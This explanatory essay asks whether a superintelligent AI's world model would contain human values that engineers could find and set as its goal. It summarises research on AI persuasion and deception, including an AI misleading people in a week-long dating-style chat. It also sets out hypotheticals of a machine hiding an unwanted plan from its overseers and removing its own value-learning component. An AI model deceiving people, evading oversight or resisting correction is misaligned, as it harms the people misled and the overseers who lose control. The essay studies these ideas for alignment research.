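# Finding human values inside a superintelligent system's world model

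## World models, clusters and targets

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Nobody has yet described what people care about precisely enough for a machine to use. One proposed workaround draws on the knowledge of a superintelligent system, meaning one that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. To predict or deceive people, the system would need a detailed model of them, and that model would presumably include something resembling human values, the things people care about for their own sake. Engineers could then look for that part of the model and make it the system's goal, without having to define values themselves.

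### How prediction produces latent variables

A system's world model is the part that represents how the world works and that the system uses to make predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. This usage owes much to *World Models* by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who built an agent in two parts. They first trained a large neural network, without a task, to compress and predict what happens in a simulated environment. They then trained a much smaller controller to carry out a task using the large network.

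In that design, the engineers know where the world model is because they made it a separate component. A language model, a network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, has no such component. Researchers have to investigate whether it contains a world model at all, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the findings as mixed and the term as lacking a precise definition.

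A camera example shows why we might expect a world model to contain a quantity for an object such as a tree. Suppose a system's only job is to predict the next frame from a camera above a street. The camera delivers brightness values, none of them labelled "tree". In the images, a thousand green patches sway together, turn brown in the same weeks, and reappear unchanged after a van passes in front of them. The system could store each of these regularities separately, but representing a single tree accounts for all of them far more briefly. Once the system has a quantity for the tree's presence and condition, it needs few direct links between patches, because the tree explains why they agree.

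A quantity like this, which a system infers rather than observes, is called a latent variable. People infer many of them. In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that trees, rocks and cars are all latent variables for humans, whose eyes detect only light. He adds that examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern.

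The same reasoning applies to text, and here there is some mathematics. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts *c* generate both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y* (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The right prediction is then

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x).

In words: work out how likely each combination of concepts is, given the text so far, and average what each would lead to. Nothing in the equation obliges a network to calculate p(c | x) as a separate step. Liu and colleagues prove, however, that under certain conditions the network's internal numbers f(x) come close to

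f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = c_i | x)]_i + b,

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a constant, and the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts. So the network ends up holding a reshuffled version of the probabilities of the hidden concepts, though its training never mentioned them. The conditions matter. Training must have reached the true probabilities, the vocabulary must be varied enough, the text must nearly determine the concepts behind it, and the concepts' probabilities must not shift too sharply from one token to another. The proof also begins by assuming that some set of discrete concepts generated the text. Which human notions belong to that set is not something it can establish.

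### Reading a concept out of a network

A representation is a pattern inside a system that stands for something. It may be a single artificial neuron or a larger structure, and researchers very often look for a direction.

The word needs explaining. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 of them in its main stream at each layer for each token. A list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a way of moving from one point to another. To look for a "tree" direction, a researcher could run the network on many sentences about trees and many similar sentences about something else, average the activations h in each set, and subtract:

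d = mean(h_tree) − mean(h_other), rescaled to length 1.

We can then read the concept out of a new sentence by multiplying the sentence's activations by d, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A high total suggests that the sentence is about trees. This is much like measuring how far north a town lies while ignoring how far east it is.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent many features as directions in their internal space. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), it covers simple attributes, such as the language of a text, and more complex notions, such as truthfulness or political ideology. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. In a classic example, the step from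 "women" to "men" in a network's space is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king".

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on 27 such contrasts, each built from words differing in one two-valued concept. For each contrast, they calculated a direction by subtraction and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each classifier aligned with the direction for its own concept much more than with the other 26. These word contrasts are much simpler than a concept like "what people value".

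Even where the hypothesis holds, a direction can represent more than the intended concept. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), empirical work overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis, but networks pack many features into overlapping regions of the same space, which is called superposition. A direction calculated from a limited set of examples can therefore include other concepts that happened to appear alongside the intended one. If most of the tree sentences mention parks, the "tree" direction will partly represent parks.

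The general tool for reading information out of a network is a probe, a small function trained on the network's activations to predict some feature of the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this idea to say that a network contains a world model if a simple function maps its internal state to a simplified picture of whatever produced its input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations give its position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a powerful enough probe could do the recognising itself, and researchers would then learn little about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also ask whether an equally simple function could have extracted the same picture from the raw input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of social and geographical facts, so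 finding such a map inside a network does not prove that the network computed it.

One case concerns a latent variable about people. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They did not train it to judge the reviewers' mood, but a single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, well enough to match the best sentiment classifiers of the time.

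### Clusters and the features that define them

A system could define endlessly many categories, and the usual explanation for why "tree" is worth a variable is that trees form a cluster. In his 2008 essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its characteristics. Points near one another form a cluster, a group of cases that resemble each other in many respects, so that a few known features predict the rest.

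Here are six objects on a street, with invented scores from 0 to 10 on four features.

| No. | Object | Roughness of surface | Leaf cover | Moisture inside | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | Birch | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Pine | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Lamp post | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Flagpole | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Telegraph pole | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A passer-by can see an object's roughness and leaf cover, but measuring its moisture requires a drill, and measuring its growth takes a year. Without using the visible features, someone would have to guess the street's average for every object, 4 for moisture and 3 for growth, and the squared errors would add up to 114. If they used those features to sort the objects into trees and poles, they could guess a moisture of 7 and growth of 6 for each tree, and 1 and 0 for each pole, which would reduce the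 total to 6. A new object with a roughness of 7 and a leaf cover of 8 would almost certainly be moist and growing.

The objects can also be grouped by whether their number is divisible by three. Anyone can apply this rule, and it never produces a doubtful case. It puts the pine and the telegraph pole in one group and the other four objects in the other. Both groups average 4 for moisture and 3 for growth, the same as the whole street, so knowing an object's group doesn't help predict its hidden features, and the squared errors stay at 114.

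A sharp boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for a category to be useful. In Yudkowsky's example, robins and sparrows sit close together near the centre of the cluster of birds, while penguins and ostriches lie further out, and there may be no property that every bird has and everything else lacks. The description "feathered flying things" still directs a listener to the right cluster, even though penguins do not fly.

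The distance between two objects depends on which features are counted. With the four features in the table, the telegraph pole lies about 3.6 units from the lamp post and about 12.2 from the pine (the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences). But a telegraph pole is typically the trunk of a felled tree, so counting grain, growth rings and how well each object burns puts it close to the pine. Both measurements are correct, and both reflect real structure. A person's purposes can thus affect which features are worth counting, but this doesn't mean that the person's values determine where the boundary falls. It is a separate question whether many kinds of learner would still arrive at the same summary, which is called a natural abstraction.

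### Learning, finding and pointing

Using something inside a world model as a goal involves three separate tasks. The system has to *learn* the thing, so that its world model contains a representation of it. People have to *find* that representation among everything else in the system. And they have to *point* the system at the thing, by making it pursue what the representation stands for. The thing the system pursues is its target.

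A gardening robot's camera model, for example, may learn to represent trees merely from predicting images, and its engineers may find a direction in the model that reliably reads out "tree". That alone gives the robot no reason to keep trees alive. The engineers must also make it aim to keep the garden's trees alive rather than to get a high reading on its tree direction, which a photograph of a tree held up to the camera would also produce.

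Experiments on small language models show that finding a concept in a model's activations does not guarantee control over the related behaviour. They rely on steering, in which researchers add a direction to a network's activations while it is running and watch what changes. Holding Radford's sentiment neuron at different values made the model write favourable or unfavourable text. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that steering Gemma 2-2B worked for one behaviour and failed for another. One direction distinguished two answer formats and, when added, switched the model between them. Activations also perfectly separated invented places and people from real ones, but the direction that did so lay about 83 degrees from the one associated with declining to answer. Adding a detection direction calculated from the activations made the model fabricate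 more. The researchers warn that the angle does not predict which behaviours steering can change.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. They found a direction that distinguishes gains and losses still on paper from those already settled, a distinction that affects how people gamble. The direction also worked on new prompts, but adding it at various strengths produced a median change of zero in the model's bets. Some other intervention might still succeed, since this one used a single direction at a single layer. Even then, changing an answer would be much less than pointing, which requires giving a system a goal that it pursues across many situations.

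Wentworth points out that people's values are largely about latent variables in their own world models, meaning things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI must therefore match the variables in a person's model to something in the world or in its own model, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. Sometimes no match exists, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

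Would a superintelligent system's world model contain human values as a single concept, with nearly the same boundary for different learners, or only as a loose collection whose boundaries depend on the learner? In either case, could people find those values in the model and make the system pursue them?

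## The argument from the ability to deceive

The step from an ability to deceive people to a representation of their values rests on three premises.

1. To deceive people reliably, including in new situations, a system has to predict what they will believe and do.
2. What people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe.
3. A system with limited computation predicts people best by representing their wants compactly, because simulating their brains would cost far too much.

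If all three are true, a system that can deceive people reliably contains a representation of something resembling human values.

The argument is about an ability, so it doesn't assume that the system has a secret plan. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes deception from deceptive alignment, in which an AI understands that it is in training and behaves well to hide a goal of its own. Deception is much broader and includes any case where an AI knowingly gives someone false or misleading information. Byrnes imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever a bank account's balance rises. It might learn to send fraudulent emails without knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it. He expects powerful AIs to deceive people at least sometimes unless developers take specific steps to prevent it, because deception helps with many tasks.

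### What a swindler has to know

Suppose a swindler writes to Ruth, a retired nurse, asking for money for a children's kidney ward that doesn't exist. To do this well, he has to represent a good deal about her:

- what she believes already, for instance that she has never heard of the charity but trusts the hospital named in the letter;
- what she would conclude from a photograph of the ward, or from a missing registration number;
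- what she wants, such as treatment for sick children, enough money for her heating, and not looking foolish in front of her daughter;
- how she weighs these against one another, so that she might part with £40 but never with £4,000;
- what she would do if she had doubts, such as ringing the hospital.

A formula from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, separates her wants from her beliefs. Slightly rearranged, it gives the value V that a person places on an outcome *o*:

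V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i [V(x_i) − V(not x_i)] · [P(x_i | o) − P(x_i | not o)].

Here r(o) is the value she places on the outcome for its own sake, the x_i are other things it might bring about, and P gives her own probability estimates. Let *o* be a donation of £40. Ruth values a child's treatment at 100, its absence at 0, and the loss of £40 at −8. If she believes that her donation would raise the child's chance of treatment from 10% to 30%, the donation is worth −8 + 100 × 0.2 = 12 to her, and she gives. If she finds out that there is no ward, she no longer expects the donation to help the child, so its value to her falls to −8 and she keeps her money. The swindler manipulates her probability estimates, while the value she places on the child's treatment stays at 100.

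This knowledge is most useful when Ruth says something the swindler did not plan for. She may reply that she would rather help out on the ward than send money. Because he knows what she cares about, he can guess that she will accept an excuse about infection risk but grow suspicious if he ignores the offer. He also has to distinguish what she wants from what would convince her that she has got it. He sends a thank-you letter from a child because she wants the child treated and has no way to check. The argument is attractive for alignment because a competent deceiver has to represent the difference between a child's recovery and a convincing report of one.

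Much deception is cruder than this. A program could send out a thousand versions of a phishing email, record how many recipients click on each, vary the best ones and repeat. It might find that "Your parcel is waiting" gets three times as many clicks as "Invoice attached". The program would then be deceiving people while storing only phrases and click rates, with no variable for anyone's wish to receive a parcel. Similarly, some orchids have no model of what bees want, but their flowers look and smell enough like female bees that males try to mate with them.

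Neither example meets Byrnes's definition, since neither the program nor the flower knowingly misleads anyone. But insisting on the definition doesn't help the argument much, because we would then have to look inside a system to find out whether its successes counted as deception, when we had hoped to use its deception to infer what was inside.

Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on the words "reliably" and "in new situations". A phishing template stops working when people's habits change, and fixing it takes thousands more attempts. An AI trying to deceive a handful of alert overseers about something unprecedented would get very few attempts, and a single failure might get it shut down. Premise 1 seems right for that kind of deception.

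### Four ways to contain human values

Even if the premises hold, "contains" in the conclusion can mean several things. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including whatever depends on their values, so in one sense it would contain those values completely. But nothing in the model would identify which parts of it represent those values. Anyone who wanted to use them as a goal would have to work out which pattern in an enormous list of molecules amounts to Ruth's concern for sick children. The simulation would help with that about as much as access to Ruth herself. Wentworth makes the same point about trees in a molecular model of a forest.

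We can distinguish four grades of containing something.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Support from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Someone with unlimited time and computation could work out the values from the system's state | A simulation of every molecule in Ruth | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Decodable | Researchers have a workable procedure for reading the values out | A probe that recovers Ruth's preferences from a network's activations | Premises 1 and 2, but only in part |
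| Compact variable | The system uses a simple representation of the values when it makes predictions | A direction that tracks how much Ruth cares about sick children | Premise 3 |
| Goal | The system pursues what the representation stands for | A system that tries to get sick children treated | None |

Under premise 1, the system must have information about behaviour. Premise 2 adds that this must include information about wants, because predictions that ignored wants would fail wherever wants affected behaviour. Researchers could then decode some of this information by asking the system to predict Ruth's choices in ten thousand situations and fitting a set of wants to the answers.

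They would then face the same difficulties as someone watching Ruth herself. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a man takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Perfectly predicting what he will pick up doesn't show which explanation is right. Only premise 3 gives a reason to expect a separate, simple quantity for what he wants. No premise establishes the fourth grade, just as the swindler's accurate picture of Ruth's kindness doesn't make him kind.

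### Why a limited system might represent wants compactly

Premise 3 is about limited computing capacity. Wentworth notes that a molecular simulation doesn't need summaries, because it tracks every detail, and that real systems won't have anywhere near that capacity for the foreseeable future. They have to summarise, and "She wants the child treated" is a very short summary that helps predict what Ruth will do across thousands of possible conversations.

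A learner saves even more effort if a few basic wants explain many others. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. The cousin presumably values his health, and scorpions threaten it. The same reasoning predicts how people would feel about catastrophes that have never happened. On this view, even wants as varied as fast cars, free speech, burgers and the survival of the tiger have a structure that a learner could use.

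Wentworth thinks there is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He uses "embedding" to mean how the model represents the values, which would be simple if, for instance, a single direction represented them. His main evidence is that networks have simple representations of other complicated things, such as trees. He admits that values are a less straightforward case because, unlike trees, they are a property of an object rather than an object, and much of his remaining doubt is about that difference.

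A predictor that uses little compute could also work in many areas without representing what people want. De Font-Reaulx mentions the music service Spotify, which predicts what listeners will like from the habits of other listeners. A system might predict most everyday behaviour from a large collection of such correlations, with one set for shopping and another for voting. De Font-Reaulx argues that these correlations fail for outcomes without precedent and for choices that depend heavily on personal circumstances. Premise 3, like premise 1, is therefore most convincing for new cases. How strongly training pushes a system towards a compact model of people's wants would depend on how many such cases it meets.

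Another difficulty is that a compact model of what influences people isn't necessarily a model of what they value. If the swindler tells Ruth that the appeal closes at midnight, he exploits a real weakness of hers, but she wouldn't say she values being rushed. Flattery and uniforms also influence people. A predictor needs to represent all these influences, and the shortest summary of them may mix Ruth's concern for children with her weakness for deadlines. Which of these influences count as values depends on how we define the word.

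It is inconsistent to fear that a superintelligent system will be a master manipulator and also suppose that it has no grasp of human concepts. This is a good reply to the most extreme doubts about whether such a system would use human concepts. A mind whose concepts had no connection with ours couldn't learn physics from our textbooks, because it would understand neither the sentences nor what the equations were about. It would have to rebuild science through slow experiments. It would be just as poor at manipulating people. For example, without any notion of what humans find easy to follow, it might offer its overseers arguments too complicated to convince them.

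The reply establishes some overlap, but perhaps only as much as manipulation requires. A system might know how to manipulate people while knowing very little about what is good for them, just as an angler can know exactly what a trout will bite on without knowing much about what is good for trout.

### How well current systems persuade and mislead

AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, discussed the stance by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

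The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Lead of the AI over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
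| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence, and one with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

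The argument from deception depends on how the AI persuaded people, and the most likely explanation is the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

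Information about the individual seems to add little to a model's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and that no method of personalising added more than one point.

These results don't show that the systems lack a model of what people want, because personalisation experiments measure what a system gains from knowing how one person differs from another. Knowledge of what nearly everyone cares about would help in every conversation, with or without personal details. In the donation experiment, the AI explained what a gift would achieve for children, an argument that works only on people who want children helped. But the researchers had instructed it to use that strategy, so its success is poor evidence that the AI would have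 worked out the strategy for itself.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied deception more directly. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%, and participants also reported trusting the AI more. A week of open conversation is a much harder test of deception than sending a phishing template. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the conversation carried on.

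The study was small, and most participants came from a university. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so the difference in apps may explain part of the gap.

### Tests of what models infer about beliefs and wishes

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel "theory of mind". In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Someone then moves the marble to a box, and the person being tested must say where Sally will look for it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version but sometimes failed altered ones, for example when the container was transparent. The review attributes many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, such as not knowing that people can see into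 a transparent bag, rather than to an inability to represent beliefs.

More recent tests require a system to use its picture of another mind. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to move people and objects between rooms until certain characters held certain beliefs. For example, a model might have to make one character wrongly believe that another was in the break room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more across settings. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both humans and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones.

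Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models with a coordination game. Two players, each with an assigned profession, had to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one version only the first player knew the other's profession, so the sensible choice for both was the word that fitted the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always managed this, while most of the models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The weaker models often treated private knowledge as if both players shared it. But most of them were small, so their failures are weak evidence about other leading systems.

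In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 AI players with 251 people in two strategic games. In one, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were algorithms that reasoned about the player to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human participants. In the other, asking GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. This is a small piece of direct support for premise 1, because the model did better when it had to make a prediction first.

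But none of these experiments requires a model to discover what someone wants. Slater's characters only watch what happens, Rocca's players both want to match, and Sohail's opponents play for points under known rules. The experiments are good evidence that the best models can keep track of beliefs, but they barely test premise 2.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues did test it in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). A persuader had to win someone over to one of three policy proposals, each with different effects on three things the person might like or dislike. The person knew only some of these effects. To succeed, the persuader had to disclose the right pieces of information, which depended on what the person knew and preferred. Telling them nothing failed, and telling them everything failed because full information favoured a proposal the persuader didn't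 want. In half the games the persuader could see what the person knew and preferred ("revealed"), and in the other half had to find out by asking ("hidden"). The table gives the success rates of human persuaders and of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Who had to be persuaded | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: humans | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responded only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
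| People acting on assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People acting on their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 used its target's preferences very well when it could see them, but did no better than chance when it had to ask. It disclosed about twice as many facts per game as human persuaders and asked fewer questions. With real people, it did at least as well as human persuaders in the hidden games, even though it asked about people's knowledge or preferences less than once per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people effectively without planning around a model of their minds. They add that o3's failure against the program might have other causes, such as weak planning over several steps. Some samples were also very small, and the 94% figure comes from 18 games.

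This means that a system's ability to mislead people doesn't prove it has a model of what they want. The argument about a superintelligent system is weakened less, because a careful overseer who ignores rhetoric and checks only the relevant facts is more like Moore's program than like a cooperative volunteer, and success against the program depended heavily on knowing its preferences. Newer models may well have improved on o3, but even a perfect score in the hidden games would show only that a model had inferred the preferences. Finding out whether it represented them as a compact variable would require examining its internals.

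### Lying as a signal of what people value

People's ability to deceive might help with decoding human values. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, starts from a more general form of the anchovy problem. People make mistakes, so any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of wants and errors, and Armstrong holds that no principled method can separate the two from behaviour alone. Yet people often notice when someone falsely claims to hold a value, because the speaker hesitates or grimaces.

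In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong argues that each person carries a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about them triggers the same reactions as lying about anything else. He proposes training an AI to detect lies about facts, where researchers can check the truth, and then giving it a large collection of statements about what people value. The statements it doesn't flag as lies would help reveal people's models of their own values.

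The method assumes that lies about values resemble lies about facts. A reader of the essay raised a more serious problem, which is that many people who misdescribe their values aren't lying. They sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals, and overlook their own behaviour that contradicts this. A lie detector would pass these statements. Another comment was that "I value animals" reveals very little even when it is true, whereas "I value animals more than economic growth" would be informative. The swindler needs this second kind of knowledge about Ruth, who cares about sick children but will still send £40 rather than £4,000.

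## Having a model of human values and being guided by it

A system that chooses its own actions has to predict what each action would lead to, and it also has to rank the results. In the simplest design, it gives each available action *a* a score,

score(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o),

and takes the action that scores highest. P(o | a) is the probability, according to the system's world model, that the action leads to outcome *o*. U(o) is the system's rating of that outcome. Whatever the system learns about people improves P, and it has no effect on U unless the designers have connected the two.

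Real systems may not have such clearly separate parts, and researchers disagree about whether language models do. But the formula shows how a system could understand human values perfectly without being guided by them.

### How a system can know what people want and ignore it

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train a simple program to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent machine that would produce as many of these signs as possible. Soares objects that the machine would best meet this goal by making vast numbers of easily made mechanical dolls that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

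Suppose that such a machine also has an excellent model of people. With invented figures, it might compare three plans like this:

| Plan | Do people want it? | Chance that people stop it | Signs of happiness if it goes ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the lives of 1,000 people | Yes | 0% | 900 | 900 |
| Build a million dolls openly | No | 90% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Build a million dolls in secret | No | 10% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

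The machine knows that nobody wants the dolls. This matters to it only because people might stop it, so it works in secret. A machine with a worse model of people might have built the dolls openly, and its owners would probably have switched it off.

Letting the machine learn its ratings from labelled examples doesn't remove the difficulty. Soares imagines a system that currently rates the dolls highly but can predict that further examples would lower the rating. Those examples would lead to a world with fewer dolls, which the system currently rates as worse. If the system can modify itself, its best plan may be to remove the part that learns from examples.

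Soares also draws a comparison with humans. We have worked out that natural selection made sex pleasant only because that led to reproduction. Understanding this doesn't usually change what people want or convince them that contraception is wrong.

This is a single case, so it shows that a system can understand a goal without being motivated by it, but not how often that will happen. The order of events also matters, because human drives took shape long before anyone had a concept of reproductive fitness. Evolution could therefore only produce drives towards things our ancestors could already recognise, such as sweet food or an attractive partner. If the concept had come first, a drive aimed directly at fitness would at least have been possible.

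### The genie that understands the wish

Some people find it hard to believe that a superintelligent system would do anything as silly as building the dolls. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Herd, 2023) describes a public debate on AI risk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an imaginary AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She called this a fallacy, arguing that a machine smarter than people in every respect would surely understand why they had made the request. Richard Loosemore, who appears to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence", had made a similar complaint earlier.

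Rob Bensinger answered this kind of argument in an essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A man asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values, and the result is a disaster. He reasons that a superintelligent genie can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody made it hate him. Bensinger explains that the genie understood exactly what the man meant but didn't have the goal of doing it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) stresses that this genie is obedient. It very precisely pursues the goal its makers gave it, and is indifferent only to what they had in mind when they wrote it.

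Bensinger considers whether the makers of a superintelligence could tell it to correct its goal later. They would begin with a "seed", a fairly weak AI that improves itself, and might instruct it to adopt their values as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. But the seed doesn't yet understand the phrase "their values", so they have to give it a test for recognising them. If the test is slightly wrong, the seed turns itself into something that passes the wrong test. The finished superintelligence could explain the mistake, but its makers would have needed that explanation when they wrote the test.

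In terms of the formula, they have to settle U while P is still poor. Bensinger's argument depends on this order, and the main objection is that the order has changed.

### Understanding that arrives early

Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett suspects that people at MIRI thought goals would be hard to specify partly because they expected machines to understand language only just before reaching human-level intelligence, too late to use that understanding when setting a goal. He quotes one of them admitting that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee language skills like those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 arriving before AI could match people in general science.

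The older arguments often used stories about wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's, you try to save your mother from a burning building by wishing for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. A 2017 MIRI talk used a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model when he was writing, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked for, and that it gave reasonable answers to moral questions.

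He doesn't accuse anyone at MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. His claim is that they saw two difficult jobs:

1. write down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
2. make an AI care about maximising that function.

Understanding human values isn't enough for a system to complete the first job, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett expected its successors to answer well enough for people to use their answers as the function. He therefore thinks MIRI's researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

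Barnett has some support for his reading of the older texts. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem with building a friendly AI was "one of communication". He meant that people would have to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples could fully settle. That sounds much like the problem of giving an AI a model of human values.

Herd explains why researchers came to regard an AI's understanding as useless for setting its goals. If an AI might improve suddenly and unpredictably, it would be reckless to let it learn much before it had safe goals. Its designers would therefore have to fix its goals at the start, when it had no concept of human values that they could refer to. Herd accepts this reasoning but thinks its premise has turned out to be false, at least for systems below human level, because deep networks learn at a fairly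 predictable pace. Designers can pause training when a network understands something of human values but isn't yet superhuman, and give it a goal that uses what it has learned.

Developers already train language models in roughly this order, first to predict text, which builds up the models' concepts, and then to behave as assistants. The contraception comparison is also weakest here, because human drives formed before anyone had a concept of reproductive fitness, whereas a language model has some concept of kindness before anyone trains it to be kind.

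The opportunity may not last, because Herd expects the smooth progress to end once a system begins to direct its own learning. He also leaves open whether goals set during the pause would survive further learning, self-modification and unfamiliar circumstances.

### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and that the hard part is getting anything into them reliably. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use the bearings if it could be built, but improving them shouldn't make us much more hopeful that anyone will build it. Barnett answered that he had explicitly distinguished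 understanding human values from caring about them, and that he was discussing a function that people could consult.

Another participant framed the dispute as a question of message length. If people had to write out human values in full, the message would be enormous, and an error anywhere in it could be disastrous. With GPT-4 available, the message could be one line of code that asks GPT-4 what is good. An opponent replied that a line of code could equally well dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up.

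The telephone comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the decision and would take minutes to answer, whereas a language model built into the system could share its information and keep up with it. But in both cases the line of code only fetches an answer, and something else has to make the system act on it. When a model answers a moral question well, it shows that we can decode part of its picture of human values, but not that the model would pursue those values if it were choosing actions for itself.

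One argument was that a preference is harder to instil than a belief because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that causes errors in biochemistry will probably cause errors in economics too, so training on almost any subject helps to correct it. But a system can excel at both subjects without caring about human welfare, so such training need not correct its preferences.

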